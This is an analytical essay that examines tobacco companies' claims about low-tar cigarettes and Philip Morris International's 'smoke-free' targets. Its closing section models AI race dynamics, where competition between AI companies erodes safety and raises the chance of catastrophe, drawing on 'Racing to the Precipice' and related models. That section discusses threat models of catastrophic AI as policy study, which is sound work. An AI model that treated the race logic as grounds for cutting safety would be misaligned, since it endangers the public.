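Smokers are addicted to nicotine, so when a cigarette gives them less of it, they compensate by taking bigger, faster or more frequent puffs, inhaling more deeply, covering the filter's ventilation holes or smoking more cigarettes. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so a smoker who recovers the lost nicotine takes in the tar as well.

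Suppose the machine takes ten puffs from an ordinary cigarette, totalling 350 millilitres of smoke, and measures 12 milligrams of tar. A "light" cigarette contains the same tobacco, but air from the holes in its filter makes up half of each puff, so the machine gets 175 millilitres of smoke and measures 6 milligrams. A person might smoke the ordinary cigarette in nine puffs of 50 millilitres, which is 450 millilitres of smoke and about 15 milligrams of tar. With the light cigarette, the same person takes twelve 50-millilitre puffs and covers half the holes, so that only a quarter of each puff is air. Those puffs total 600 millilitres, of which 450 are smoke, so the smoker again gets about 15 milligrams of tar, although the cigarette is rated at 6.

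If the smoker never touched the holes, those twelve puffs would deliver about 10 milligrams. Smoking 30 cigarettes a day instead of 20 would then make up the rest.

The puffs in this example are invented, but measurements of real smokers support the same conclusion. The National Cancer Institute found little or no relationship between a brand's nicotine rating and its smokers' blood levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Compensation tends to increase as people get used to a new brand, so a short laboratory trial can make a low-tar cigarette look better than it is.

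The manufacturers' best defence is that health officials had asked for low-tar cigarettes. In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that the less tar and nicotine in smoke, "the less harmful would be the effect", according to *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*. This was a reasonable inference from studies of mice, and it would have been correct if people smoked the way testing machines do. But the companies had recognised early on that smokers would try to keep up their nicotine intake. They had also learned that smokers abandoned brands that actually delivered less, so they designed cigarettes that would test low on the machines but still give smokers a full dose.

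### Did fewer smokers get lung cancer?

If low-tar cigarettes had been much safer, smokers' risk of lung cancer should have fallen as these cigarettes took over the market. The American Cancer Society ran two large studies of smokers more than 20 years apart, and those in the second smoked cigarettes with much lower tar readings. Their risk of lung cancer was higher than in the first study, even after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes people smoked and for how long. Lung cancer death rates among white American men peaked in 1990, but the National Cancer Institute found that changes in how many people smoked could explain the national trends without any effect from cigarette design.

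Other evidence favours filters. Many studies that compared smokers of different cigarettes at the same time found less lung cancer among those who smoked filtered ones. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* pooled such studies and found that people who smoked only filter cigarettes had a 31 percent lower risk than people who smoked only plain ones. It also looked at two of the main types of lung cancer. The risk was 48 percent lower for squamous cell carcinoma, but there was no statistically significant reduction for adenocarcinoma.

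The National Cancer Institute accepted that this pattern was too consistent to dismiss, but doubted that filters had caused it. People who choose a filtered or low-tar brand are often worried about their health, and may be more likely to quit later or cut down. Researchers who record smoking habits only once would attribute the benefit of quitting or cutting down to the type of cigarette.

Many studies also adjusted for the number of cigarettes smoked per day, which can hide compensation. The smoker in the example who switched from 20 ordinary cigarettes a day to 30 light ones has gained nothing. But a researcher would compare that person with people who smoke 30 ordinary cigarettes a day, and the light brand would look safer. *Illusion of filtration* adds that earlier studies did not account for the amount of tobacco in each cigarette, so some of the apparent benefit of filters may have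 come from burning less tobacco.

*The effect of smoking on lung cancer* describes research from 2011 which found that the move to filters seemed only to have changed the most common type of lung cancer from squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma. This fits the pooled results, in which the benefit was mostly in squamous cancers.

On balance, plain filters may have reduced the risk somewhat, but the case for low-tar cigarettes is very weak. The US Surgeon General has put a smoker's risk of lung cancer at about 14 times a non-smoker's, so even a 31 percent reduction would leave it at nearly ten times.

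Judging replacement also requires knowing what smokers would have done without the new cigarettes. The National Cancer Institute found that companies aimed low-tar brands at people who were thinking of quitting, and that many smokers chose them as an alternative to quitting. Suppose filters cut the risk by 31 percent and quitting removes it altogether. If 31 of every 100 people who switched would otherwise have quit, the harm to those 31 equals the benefit to the other 69. Quitting doesn't remove all the risk, so the true break-even number is higher, but a safer cigarette can still increase deaths if it keeps enough people smoking.

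### What the companies knew

The US government sued the major cigarette companies in 1999 under a civil racketeering law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had schemed to defraud smokers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. Before 1964 they had privately recognised the growing evidence that smoking causes disease, while jointly campaigning to deny it. She also found that they had made false and deceptive statements about the health benefits of low-tar cigarettes.

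The companies could have known from 1975 tests on smokers that light and regular cigarettes delivered the same amounts of tar and nicotine, according to industry papers that the National Cancer Institute reviewed. One of the papers, written in 1976, acknowledged that advertising light cigarettes as low in tar was deceptive. Even so, light and low-tar brands made up 83.5 percent of American cigarette sales in 2005.

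In its petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that "light" and "low-tar" had accurately summarised the results of the machine test, which the FTC had specified. This was true, but smokers cared about what they themselves inhaled, and the companies could not credibly claim to be unaware of a difference their own engineers had designed. The Court declined to hear the case. Kessler's order barred the companies from using the words and required them to publish corrections, which finally ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

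The government also accused the companies of suppressing less hazardous cigarettes, but Kessler ruled that the government had not proved the companies deliberately chose not to market them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The history of two such cigarettes helps explain why this was hard to prove.

### Liggett's XA and Reynolds's Premier

Liggett & Myers, one of the smaller American tobacco companies, began working on a safer cigarette in 1955. Its XA project added nitrates and palladium, a metal used in catalytic converters, to the tobacco so that harmful by-products would burn more completely. Tar from the XA cigarette caused far fewer tumours on mice. Liggett spent about $15 million on the project and, according to SourceWatch's *Project XA*, started stockpiling palladium for production.

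Liggett dropped the cigarette in the late 1970s. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber 2005), a legal study based on the companies' papers, reports that James Mold, a scientist who worked on the cigarette, blamed Liggett's fear of lawsuits and pressure from other tobacco companies. Reynolds's lawyers later called the story "very problematic" for the industry. But Mold's explanation is one man's account, and success with mice did not prove that the cigarette would have saved smokers' lives.

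Reynolds tried a more radical design with Premier, a cigarette launched in 1988 that heated tobacco without burning it. Philip Morris International now puts its hopes for a smoke-free future in products that do the same. Premier's smoke was mostly water and glycerol with nicotine, and lacked many of the carcinogens that burning produces. But the cigarette tasted bad and was hard to draw on. After three months, shipments were 95 percent below the company's first projections, and Reynolds withdrew Premier about four months after the launch.

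Reynolds had also forbidden its sales staff to tell customers that Premier was safer, which was the best reason for buying it. They could say that it produced a "cleaner smoke." If the company would not market the cigarette as safe, one employee wondered in a note, why "do we need to be killing ourselves to make it so!"

The company's lawyers had two reasons for the ban. Calling Premier safer would imply that Reynolds's other cigarettes were dangerous, which the industry was telling juries nobody had proved. And if Reynolds could make a safer cigarette in 1988, a dying smoker's lawyer would ask why it had not done so earlier. Its ordinary brands would then look needlessly dangerous. A company can't openly claim to make a safer cigarette while denying that cigarettes are harmful, but it can use words such as "light" and let smokers conclude that the brand is safer.

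Givelber doubts that fear of lawsuits explains the lack of safer cigarettes. British companies faced much less risk of being sued, yet they too maintained that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. Cigarette makers had other reasons to avoid health claims, since a safer brand might frighten the customers of their other brands into quitting and might bring in federal regulators. Health groups were hostile too, and the American Medical Association led an effort to have Premier regulated as a drug. Above all, smokers disliked Premier. Low-tar cigarettes sold well because they reassured smokers while still giving them the nicotine and taste they wanted, whereas smokers who switched to Premier had to give up some of the pleasure of smoking for a benefit that nobody would describe.

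### Why Philip Morris wanted regulation

In the 1990s Philip Morris and its rivals fought in court to stop the Food and Drug Administration from regulating cigarettes, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no power to do so. Philip Morris then supported giving it that power, backing a bill that failed in 2004 and the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which passed in 2009. Its main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the Act, which critics nicknamed the Marlboro Monopoly Act.

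Philip Morris may have accepted that it needed oversight. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of the company's papers, attributes its change of tactics in the late 1990s to "unprecedented legal losses and plummeting public opinion". In 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. An internal presentation in 1999 said it would be "desirable to work with regulators" on how to measure whether a product was less harmful, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute*. Working with regulators also made commercial sense, since few people would believe a cigarette company's own claims about safety, and an official finding could solve the problem Reynolds had with Premier. But at the time Philip Morris was still fighting the FDA in court.

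The Act also suited the market leader, Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes. Limits on advertising do the least harm to well-known brands. Most existing cigarettes could stay on the market, while new ones needed the FDA's permission, which a large company can best afford to seek. *Compromise or Capitulation*, a critique published when the Act was new, objected that it stopped states from setting their own standards for tobacco products. The Act also required the FDA to consider whether a rule was technically achievable and whether it would encourage smuggling, which gave the industry grounds for years of lawsuits.

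The legal losses explain why Philip Morris changed its mind when it did, but its rivals had suffered them too and still opposed the Act. Market share explains the disagreement much better. The Act could still have been good for the public, and the rivals' opposition was just as self-interested. DuPont also supported a useful rule that suited its business. Support for a rule that cost Philip Morris more than it cost its competitors would be stronger evidence that the company accepted oversight.

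The Act banned "light", "low" and "mild" as descriptions of cigarettes. It also gave the FDA, rather than manufacturers, the power to decide what counts as safer. Cigarette makers had chosen to compete on tar readings, much as BP had chosen to report injury rates, and a measure the seller chooses can improve for decades without any reduction in harm. Under the Act, a company that wants to advertise a tobacco product as less harmful must convince the FDA that the product reduces the risk to people as they actually use it. It must also show a benefit to the population as a whole, taking into account smokers who would otherwise have quit and people who would otherwise never have started.

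## Philip Morris International's promise of a smoke-free future

PMI is a separate company from Altria, which supported the 2009 Act. Altria was PMI's American parent until 2008, when it split off its foreign business. Since then Altria has sold Marlboro in the United States and PMI has sold it abroad. In 2016 PMI committed to a "smoke-free future", in which less harmful products would replace its cigarettes. That is what premise 4 requires, and outsiders can check PMI's progress because it reports its cigarette shipments to investors every quarter.

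PMI's main new product is IQOS, a device launched in 2014 that heats a short stick of tobacco instead of burning it. PMI also sells e-cigarettes and ZYN nicotine pouches, which users tuck under the lip. It calls all of these products "smoke-free". Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International* reports that PMI paid Altria $2.7 billion for the American rights to IQOS and began selling it in Austin, Texas, in March 2025.

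### Less exposure and less disease

Most of the harmful chemicals in cigarette smoke come from burning. IQOS heats tobacco enough to release nicotine in an aerosol, but not enough to burn it fully. *Awareness of Marketing of Heated Tobacco Products and Cigarettes* cites some evidence that the tobacco may still burn a little.

In July 2020 the FDA authorised the sale of IQOS as a "modified risk" product, as Filter's *Why Japan's Huge Drop in Smoking Is a Story Prohibitionists Ignore* recounts. It let PMI tell Americans that switching completely from cigarettes to IQOS reduces the body's exposure to harmful chemicals. Despite the label, the FDA did not accept that PMI had shown a lower risk of disease. It authorised IQOS under a separate, easier route in the 2009 Act, meant for products that are too new for long-term evidence.

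A drop in exposure may not reduce disease proportionally. The chemicals that fell least might cause much of the disease, or a small dose might do nearly as much harm as a large one. *Recent Trends in Cigarette and HTP Use in Japan*, a review of the research, finds that the expected health benefits are based on lower emissions and on toxicology. No long-term study has yet measured the overall effect on users' health. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, and IQOS has been on sale for twelve years.

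Low-tar cigarettes also looked safer, but smokers could get the tar back by puffing harder. The case for IQOS is better because heating tobacco produces less of many harmful chemicals in the first place, so smokers can't get them back the same way. A smoker who switches completely is therefore probably better off, though nobody knows by how much.

### Three targets, all missed

PMI set its target for cigarettes in June 2020, four years after the pledge. It said that by 2025 it would cut its annual shipments by 22 percent, from 707 billion cigarettes to under 550 billion, and raise shipments of smoke-free products from 60 billion units to over 250 billion. PMI called these targets "aspirational". *Analysis of Philip Morris International’s ‘aspirational’ target for its 2025 cigarette shipments* (Mehegan, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2023 PMI had added the aim of earning more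 than half its revenue from smoke-free products by 2025.

The results, published by Philip Morris International (2026), were as follows.

| Measure | Target for 2025 | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes shipped | under 550 billion | 607.4 billion |
| Smoke-free units shipped | over 250 billion | 179.1 billion |
| Smoke-free share of revenue | over 50 percent | 41.5 percent |

Smoke-free products brought in $16.9 billion of PMI's $40.6 billion in revenue. That is a large business to have built in about a decade, even though PMI missed the target. El Plural's *Philip Morris supera los 11.400 millones en ingresos* (2026) reported that their share of revenue was still only somewhat above 40 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

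PMI's cigarette shipments fell by 14 percent between 2019 and 2025, with most of the fall in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In 2025 they fell by 1.5 percent, but PMI raised its prices, so its revenue from cigarettes and other burned tobacco still grew by 2.5 percent, to $23.8 billion.

The revenue target is a poor test of whether smoke-free products are replacing cigarettes, because PMI could meet it without selling fewer cigarettes. If smoke-free products had brought in $24 billion in 2025 instead of $16.9 billion, they would have supplied just over half of PMI's revenue, and PMI could still have shipped 607 billion cigarettes. The target for smoke-free shipments has the same fault. Of the three targets, only the one for cigarettes required PMI to sell fewer of them.

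### Was the cigarette target ambitious?

Mehegan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bath, asked whether PMI would have had to change anything to meet the cigarette target. They took quarterly shipment figures for January 2008 to September 2023 from PMI's financial reports. Shipments began to fall in 2012, so the researchers compared the trend from 2020 onwards with the earlier trend from 2012 to 2019.

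They projected each trend forward to 2025 with three statistical models, to make sure that the answer did not depend on the method. The simplest was a straight line. The second, known as ARIMA, predicts each quarter from the quarters before it. The third, ETS, estimates the underlying trend and the seasonal pattern separately and then combines them. The forecasts for 2025, in billions of cigarettes, were:

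| Model | If the 2012–2019 trend continued | If the 2020–2023 trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 549.2 | 620.6 |
| ARIMA | 508.1 | 615.9 |
| ETS | 510.3 | 623.2 |

On all three models, PMI would have met its target if shipments had kept falling as they had before 2020. Mehegan and colleagues say it would have done so easily. That is true of the second and third models, but on the first, a straight line, shipments end up less than a billion below the target of 550 billion.

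The old trend can also reasonably be measured in percentages, since a shrinking business often loses a similar share of its sales each year. According to the study, PMI's cigarette sales fell by an average of 3.7 percent a year between 2013 and 2020. At that rate, sales would have fallen from 707 billion cigarettes in 2019 to about 563 billion in 2025, and PMI would have had to cut them slightly faster to reach its target. The study's description of the target as "highly conservative" is therefore a bit strong, but on any of these calculations the target was close to what PMI could have expected without changing course.

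A target that only matches the existing decline in cigarette shipments is no evidence of change, even if the company meets it. Suppose two companies each ship 700 billion cigarettes a year, and each has been losing 30 billion a year because governments raise taxes and smokers quit. One is trying hard to get out of cigarettes and the other is doing nothing. Both promise to be down to 550 billion in five years. The second company can keep its promise by waiting, so observers could not use the result to distinguish the two. They could do so only if the target were well below the trend.

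### Why the decline stalled

After 2020, PMI's shipments departed from the old trend and almost stopped falling. All three models fit the new figures with a flat or nearly flat line. The 2025 result was a little lower than the new trend implied but well above the target. The study concludes that PMI is not transforming itself. Four of the study's authors receive money from Bloomberg Philanthropies through an anti-tobacco campaign, but the study uses PMI's own shipment figures.

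The stall in the decline of PMI's cigarette sales is weaker evidence against the company than it looks, because the decline also slowed across the rest of the industry. Outside China, where a state company sells almost all the cigarettes, total sales fell by 2.6 percent a year from 2013 to 2020, but by only 0.7 percent a year over the next two years. PMI's sales fell faster than the market's in the first period and at about the same rate in the second. Shipments had also dropped sharply in 2020, and a trend measured from an unusually bad year tends to look flat.

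Cigarette sales at British American Tobacco, PMI's largest competitor, fell by 3 percent a year from 2020 to 2022, over three times as fast as PMI's. Yet British American Tobacco earned only 15 percent of its 2022 revenue from products other than cigarettes, while PMI earned almost 32 percent. Two years of sales are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that the company with the bigger smoke-free business was moving away from cigarettes faster.

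PMI can fairly object that IQOS was on sale for most of the period from which the researchers took the old trend. If IQOS was already replacing cigarettes by 2019, then "more of the same" would have been a real achievement. Shipments began to fall two years before IQOS existed, so IQOS can't be the whole explanation, but the old trend doesn't show what would have happened without it either. PMI's worldwide totals don't show how much of the fall was due to IQOS, or how many smokers gave up another company's cigarettes for it. Measuring those effects requires data from a country where heated tobacco arrived quickly and became popular.

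### Japan

Japan is that country, and it provides the best evidence that PMI's new products replace cigarettes. *What Is Accounting for the Rapid Decline in Cigarette Sales in Japan?* reports that cigarette sales fell slowly from 195.3 billion in 2011 to 182.3 billion in 2015, when heated tobacco was only beginning to spread. By 2019 they had fallen to 120.9 billion, and the Japanese were buying 37.1 billion heated tobacco sticks a year, most of them for IQOS.

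These figures pass the test that PMI's own target failed, because cigarette sales fell faster than they had before 2015. At the earlier pace, sales would have been about 169 billion in 2019, but they were 48 billion lower. That gap is larger than the sales of heated tobacco, so the new product did not merely add to cigarette sales.

Something else could have caused the fall in cigarette sales. PMI launched IQOS at different times in different regions of Japan, so in *Effect of IQOS introduction on cigarette sales*, Stoklosa, Cahn and colleagues compared the regional launch dates with monthly shop sales from 2014 to 2018. A national change, such as a shift in attitudes to smoking, would have reached all the regions at about the same time. Instead, cigarette sales began to fall as IQOS arrived. This is good evidence that IQOS caused the fall, and it comes from researchers who worked for the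 American Cancer Society and had no interest in flattering PMI.

The evidence is less clear after 2018. Cigarette sales per person kept falling by about 7 percent a year until 2023, but Japan also raised tobacco taxes several times between 2018 and 2021 and restricted indoor smoking in 2020. The indoor rules were less strict for heated tobacco, which people could still use in designated rooms. Those policies probably caused some of the continued fall, perhaps partly by making IQOS more convenient than cigarettes.

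Sales also can't show whether individual smokers switched. *Nationwide trends in cigarette, heated tobacco product, e‐cigarette, and multiple‐product use* (Mizuno, Inoura and colleagues, 2026) used surveys of random samples of people in Japan aged 15 to 64. Between 2017 and 2025, the share who had smoked a cigarette in the past month fell from 20.7 to 12.3 percent, while the share who had used heated tobacco rose from 5.3 to 11.7 percent. Use of any tobacco fell much less, from 24.3 to 21.0 percent.

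Some heated tobacco users still smoke cigarettes, which is known as dual use. *Recent Trends in Cigarette and HTP Use in Japan* warns that this may worsen health rather than improve it. In the survey by Mizuno and colleagues, about a third of heated tobacco users in 2025 had also smoked in the past month. Odani and Tabuchi (2026), in *Trends and transition dynamics of heated tobacco product use in Japan, 2015–2025*, found that more than half had. Odani and Tabuchi drew their respondents from an internet panel, so the lower figure is probably more accurate. Both surveys count anyone who smoked even one cigarette in the past month as a smoker, including people who may have switched almost completely.

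Odani and Tabuchi followed many of the same people from one year to the next. They found that after 2018, smokers continued to move to heated tobacco, but a growing number of new users were people who had used tobacco in the past but not in the previous month. IQOS is probably an improvement for a smoker, but it is a step back for someone who had quit. Only 1.4 percent of people who had never smoked were using heated tobacco in 2025.

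The evidence from Japan therefore supports premise 4 for cigarettes, at least in the early years. The health benefit there is much less certain, and depends on how harmful heated tobacco turns out to be and how many of its users would otherwise have quit altogether.

### Marlboro where IQOS is not on sale

PMI told investors that something like this is now happening in many countries. In Philip Morris International's *2025 Fourth-Quarter Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Emmanuel Babeau estimated that industry-wide cigarette sales fell by around 3 percent in 2025 in markets where smoke-free products were available, but were broadly flat where governments did not permit such products or few people used them. The comparison is suggestive, but PMI did not choose its markets at random. The countries where it sells most IQOS devices include Japan and much of Europe, where smoking was already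 declining before IQOS appeared.

The company also said that smoke-free products now bring in more than half of its revenue in 27 markets and more than three-quarters in eight of them. One of the eight is the United States, where PMI has no cigarettes to replace because Altria sells them. Its success there comes mostly from ZYN.

Critics focus more on the other markets. A University of Bath briefing says tobacco companies still promote cigarettes, especially in poorer countries and in places where governments ban the newer products. The campaign group STOP writes on Expose Tobacco that PMI kept spending billions on marketing cigarettes while presenting falling sales as proof of its transformation. PMI's shipments fit the geographical part of this criticism. In the last quarter of 2025, 57 percent of its cigarettes went to a region that includes South and Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Africa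 and several former Soviet countries. Shipments there fell by 0.2 percent, compared with 3.9 percent in Europe and 10.5 percent in East Asia and Australia.

PMI has a reasonable answer to part of this. It can't replace cigarettes with IQOS where IQOS is illegal, and a government that bans the less harmful product while allowing the more harmful one bears some of the blame. But a ban on IQOS doesn't require PMI to advertise Marlboro, and it doesn't explain why PMI, according to Mehegan and colleagues, has kept launching new cigarette brands, buying cigarette companies and opposing effective tobacco control.

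PMI says it keeps its cigarette business strong because it pays for the alternatives. Its chief executive, Jacek Olczak, called cigarettes and other burned tobacco a "critical backbone" that supplies money, infrastructure and contact with smokers. These products still earn more than half of PMI's gross profit, so the argument was surely true in the early years. It is harder to accept now that the smoke-free business earns $11.7 billion a year in gross profit, at a higher margin than cigarettes. That margin gives PMI a commercial reason to move smokers to IQOS, but it has an equally good reason to keep selling cigarettes to smokers who don't switch. In 2025, Marlboro's share of the cigarette market outside the United States and China reached a record high.

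After announcing its smoke-free goal, PMI also set up and funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which in 2018 launched an index rating the large tobacco companies, including PMI, on how far they had transformed themselves. Anyone who doubts PMI is unlikely to be persuaded by an index that exists because of PMI. The index did include phasing out smoked tobacco among its core measures, as Edwards and Hoek (2026) acknowledge in *PMI’s 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk ‘smoke-free world’ rhetoric*, but they argue that the company's latest results call its claims into question. The most useful figures for testing PMI's pledge came from its ordinary reports to shareholders, which the law punishes companies for falsifying.

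### If PMI meant to end cigarettes

Mehegan and colleagues quote a demanding definition, under which a tobacco company is transforming only if it makes "substantial, rapid and verifiable progress" towards ending cigarette sales within five years, in every country where it operates. PMI is far from meeting it. The company would probably answer, as it did in 2017, that if it withdrew its cigarettes, its competitors would sell theirs instead. That answer has some force, because if PMI sold Marlboro to another company, smokers could go on buying it, just as BP's oilfields can keep producing for a new owner.

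This answer doesn't cover several things PMI could do. It could stop launching cigarette brands and buying cigarette companies. It could also ask governments to raise cigarette taxes and end cigarette sales by law, which would bind its competitors too. DuPont similarly supported limits on CFCs for all producers, and PMI, like DuPont, has a profitable substitute to sell once the old product is gone.

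PMI could also withdraw its cigarettes first from countries where most of its revenue comes from smoke-free products. It would lose relatively little there, and smokers who wanted an alternative could easily find one. If most of its former customers moved to IQOS, other governments and companies would have strong evidence that a phase-out can work. If most of those customers bought a competitor's cigarettes instead, PMI would have much better support for the argument it made in 2017.

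The easiest step would be for PMI to set a better target. Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Releases Value Report 2025, Sets Value Plan 2030+* describes PMI's 2025 programme as complete and says a new plan will now guide the company. PMI expects its cigarette shipments to fall by around 3 percent in 2026. If they fell at that rate every year, it would still ship about 520 billion cigarettes in 2030. The public would therefore learn very little from a promise to cut shipments to 500 billion by then, but PMI would struggle to keep a promise of 300 billion unless it really were replacing its cigarettes.

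## Whether staying ahead makes the race more dangerous

An AI company that gets ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and a company in a hurry may take less care. Tobacco is different, because other companies have no reason to make their cigarettes more dangerous when PMI sells more IQOS devices. Premise 5 requires the harm from this acceleration in AI to be smaller than the good the careful firm does. Nobody has measured either, but simple arithmetic shows how large the harm would have to be to outweigh the good.

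### How much haste cancels the benefit

Suppose that the first company to build very powerful AI determines how things turn out, and that each company has some chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets there first. Call the careful firm's chance of being first q. Then:

total risk = q × the careful firm's risk + (1 − q) × its rivals' risk

If the firm had stayed out, one of its rivals would have been first, so the total would have been the rivals' risk alone.

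If, for illustration, the rivals' risk is 30 percent, the careful firm's is 15 percent, and q is one third, the firm's presence cuts the total risk from 30 percent to 25. A third of 15 is 5, and two thirds of 30 is 20. This assumes that the rivals take as much care as they would have taken without the firm. The table shows what happens if they take less care or more.

| Case | q | Careful firm's risk | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
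|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm stays out | 0 | – | 30% | 30% |
| It takes part and nobody hurries | 1/3 | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| Its rivals hurry | 1/3 | 15% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Everyone hurries | 1/3 | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| It is a weak contender and its rivals hurry a little | 1/10 | 15% | 31.7% | 30% |
| Its rivals copy its safety methods | 1/3 | 15% | 27% | 23% |

In the third row, the careful firm does no good, although it is less than half as dangerous as its rivals. The fourth row also accounts for haste inside the firm. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

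A rise in rivals' risk cancels the benefit when it equals q/(1 − q) times the gap between their risk and the firm's, where q is the firm's chance of being first. A firm with an even chance of being first could push its rivals' risk from 30 to 45 percent before it did any net harm, while a firm with one chance in ten could push it only to 31.7 percent. So a company strong enough to worry the leaders but unlikely to win is in the worst position to make a stewardship claim, which is a real argument for leading instead of following. But the money and talent that raise a firm's chance of winning also give its rivals more reason to hurry, so q and the rivals' risk probably rise together.

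The last row adds the standard-setting effect. Haste raises the rivals' risk and the leader's good example lowers it, so the net change depends on which effect is stronger.

The sum treats all rivals as alike, but the total risk depends on which rival's chances of winning the careful firm reduces. Suppose it has two rivals, equally likely to win without it, with risks of 20 and 40 percent. The total falls from 30 percent to about 22 if the careful firm's one-third chance of winning comes entirely from the riskier rival, but only to about 28 if it comes entirely from the safer one.

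The sum also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. If the others carry on and build powerful AI too, each has its own chance of causing a catastrophe. Two companies with independent risks of 30 percent have a 51 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. A third company with a risk of 15 percent raises that to 58 percent, even if nobody hurries. Amodei's partial answer is that he expects well-directed AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If so, a careful winner could reduce the danger from the companies that finish later.

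The sum leaves out time, which is probably its most important omission. If one more strong competitor brings powerful AI forward by two years, governments have two fewer years to pass laws and set up inspections, and researchers have two fewer years to learn how to control it. That could raise every company's risk, including the careful firm's. But people would also get the medical and other benefits of AI sooner, which the sum ignores because it counts only catastrophes.

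### Why a race makes teams less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can make teams take risks they would not take alone. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

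A team that lowers its safety from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 0.2 to its score, but its chance of causing a disaster if it wins rises from 30 to 50 percent. When µ is large, skill decides most races, so lowering safety helps a team little.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

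In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e to that team, where s is the chance that the AI works and e is enmity, or how much the team prefers its own success to a rival's. But the cut also adds danger in the races the team would have won anyway, a loss of d/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, so more teams or more enmity mean less safety.

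Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With µ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
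| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams nearly always makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Information does harm because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader with a capability of 0.9 and a second team at 0.4, the lead is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a new team joins with a capability of 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent, although the newcomer never wins. A company that stays just behind the frontier to avoid speeding it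 up could therefore still make the leader less careful. By the same reasoning, a company with a long lead can take more precautions and still win, which gives a careful firm another reason to want one.

The model can't test a stewardship claim directly, because its teams differ in capability but not in how much they care about safety, and one team's example can't improve another's methods. But it suggests a danger for a firm that believes its own claim. Such a firm expects a rival's victory to turn out badly. That belief has much the same effect as enmity, since it makes losing seem worse and gives the firm more reason to take risks to avoid it.

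An experiment gives this some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired people and had them choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The researchers varied how dangerous the unsafe choice could become. People's choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk or their own attitude to it. However, the danger in the experiment fell on the person who took it, and companies have boards and lawyers who may react differently.

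### What a third company does to the speed

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not represent time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models AI companies from the point at which AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Slower progress between these points gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them, so each company considers only part of the danger it adds. But a head start improves a company's own chance of winning the market.

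In the model, the passage takes about 28 months with two companies, and the chance of a catastrophe is 53 percent. With three companies it takes 18 months and the chance is 75 percent, and with four it takes under 15 months and the chance is 81 percent. The whole increase comes from the faster pace, because the model divides the danger so that adding companies at the same pace would not raise it.

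The model adds up the danger from each company, so it can be used to estimate roughly how careful the third would have to be to make up for joining the race. Even if the third company were perfectly safe, the other two would have about a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if they kept up the pace of a three-company race, compared with 53 percent in a race between two. On these numbers, the third company could not make up the difference through its own care alone and would also have to make its rivals safer. The estimate is rough because a perfectly safe competitor might change how the others behave.

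These results depend heavily on the model's inputs. Two of them, the 75 percent figure and the 18 months, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that three racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and it sets the value of early arrival high enough to explain that choice. If a head start is worth half as much, the risk with three companies falls to 49 percent.

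The value of going slowly depends on safety research. At the racing pace, one more month of delay at every company lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about two percentage points. If nobody learned anything from safety research, delay would only mean more months of living with dangerous systems, and even companies acting together would not slow down.

The model also gives each new company its own computing power, which adds to the industry's total. If Karnofsky is right that competitors would take over the investment and much of the talent, the third company's departure would reduce the risk by less than these figures suggest, though it might still reduce it somewhat. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, keep the industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed.

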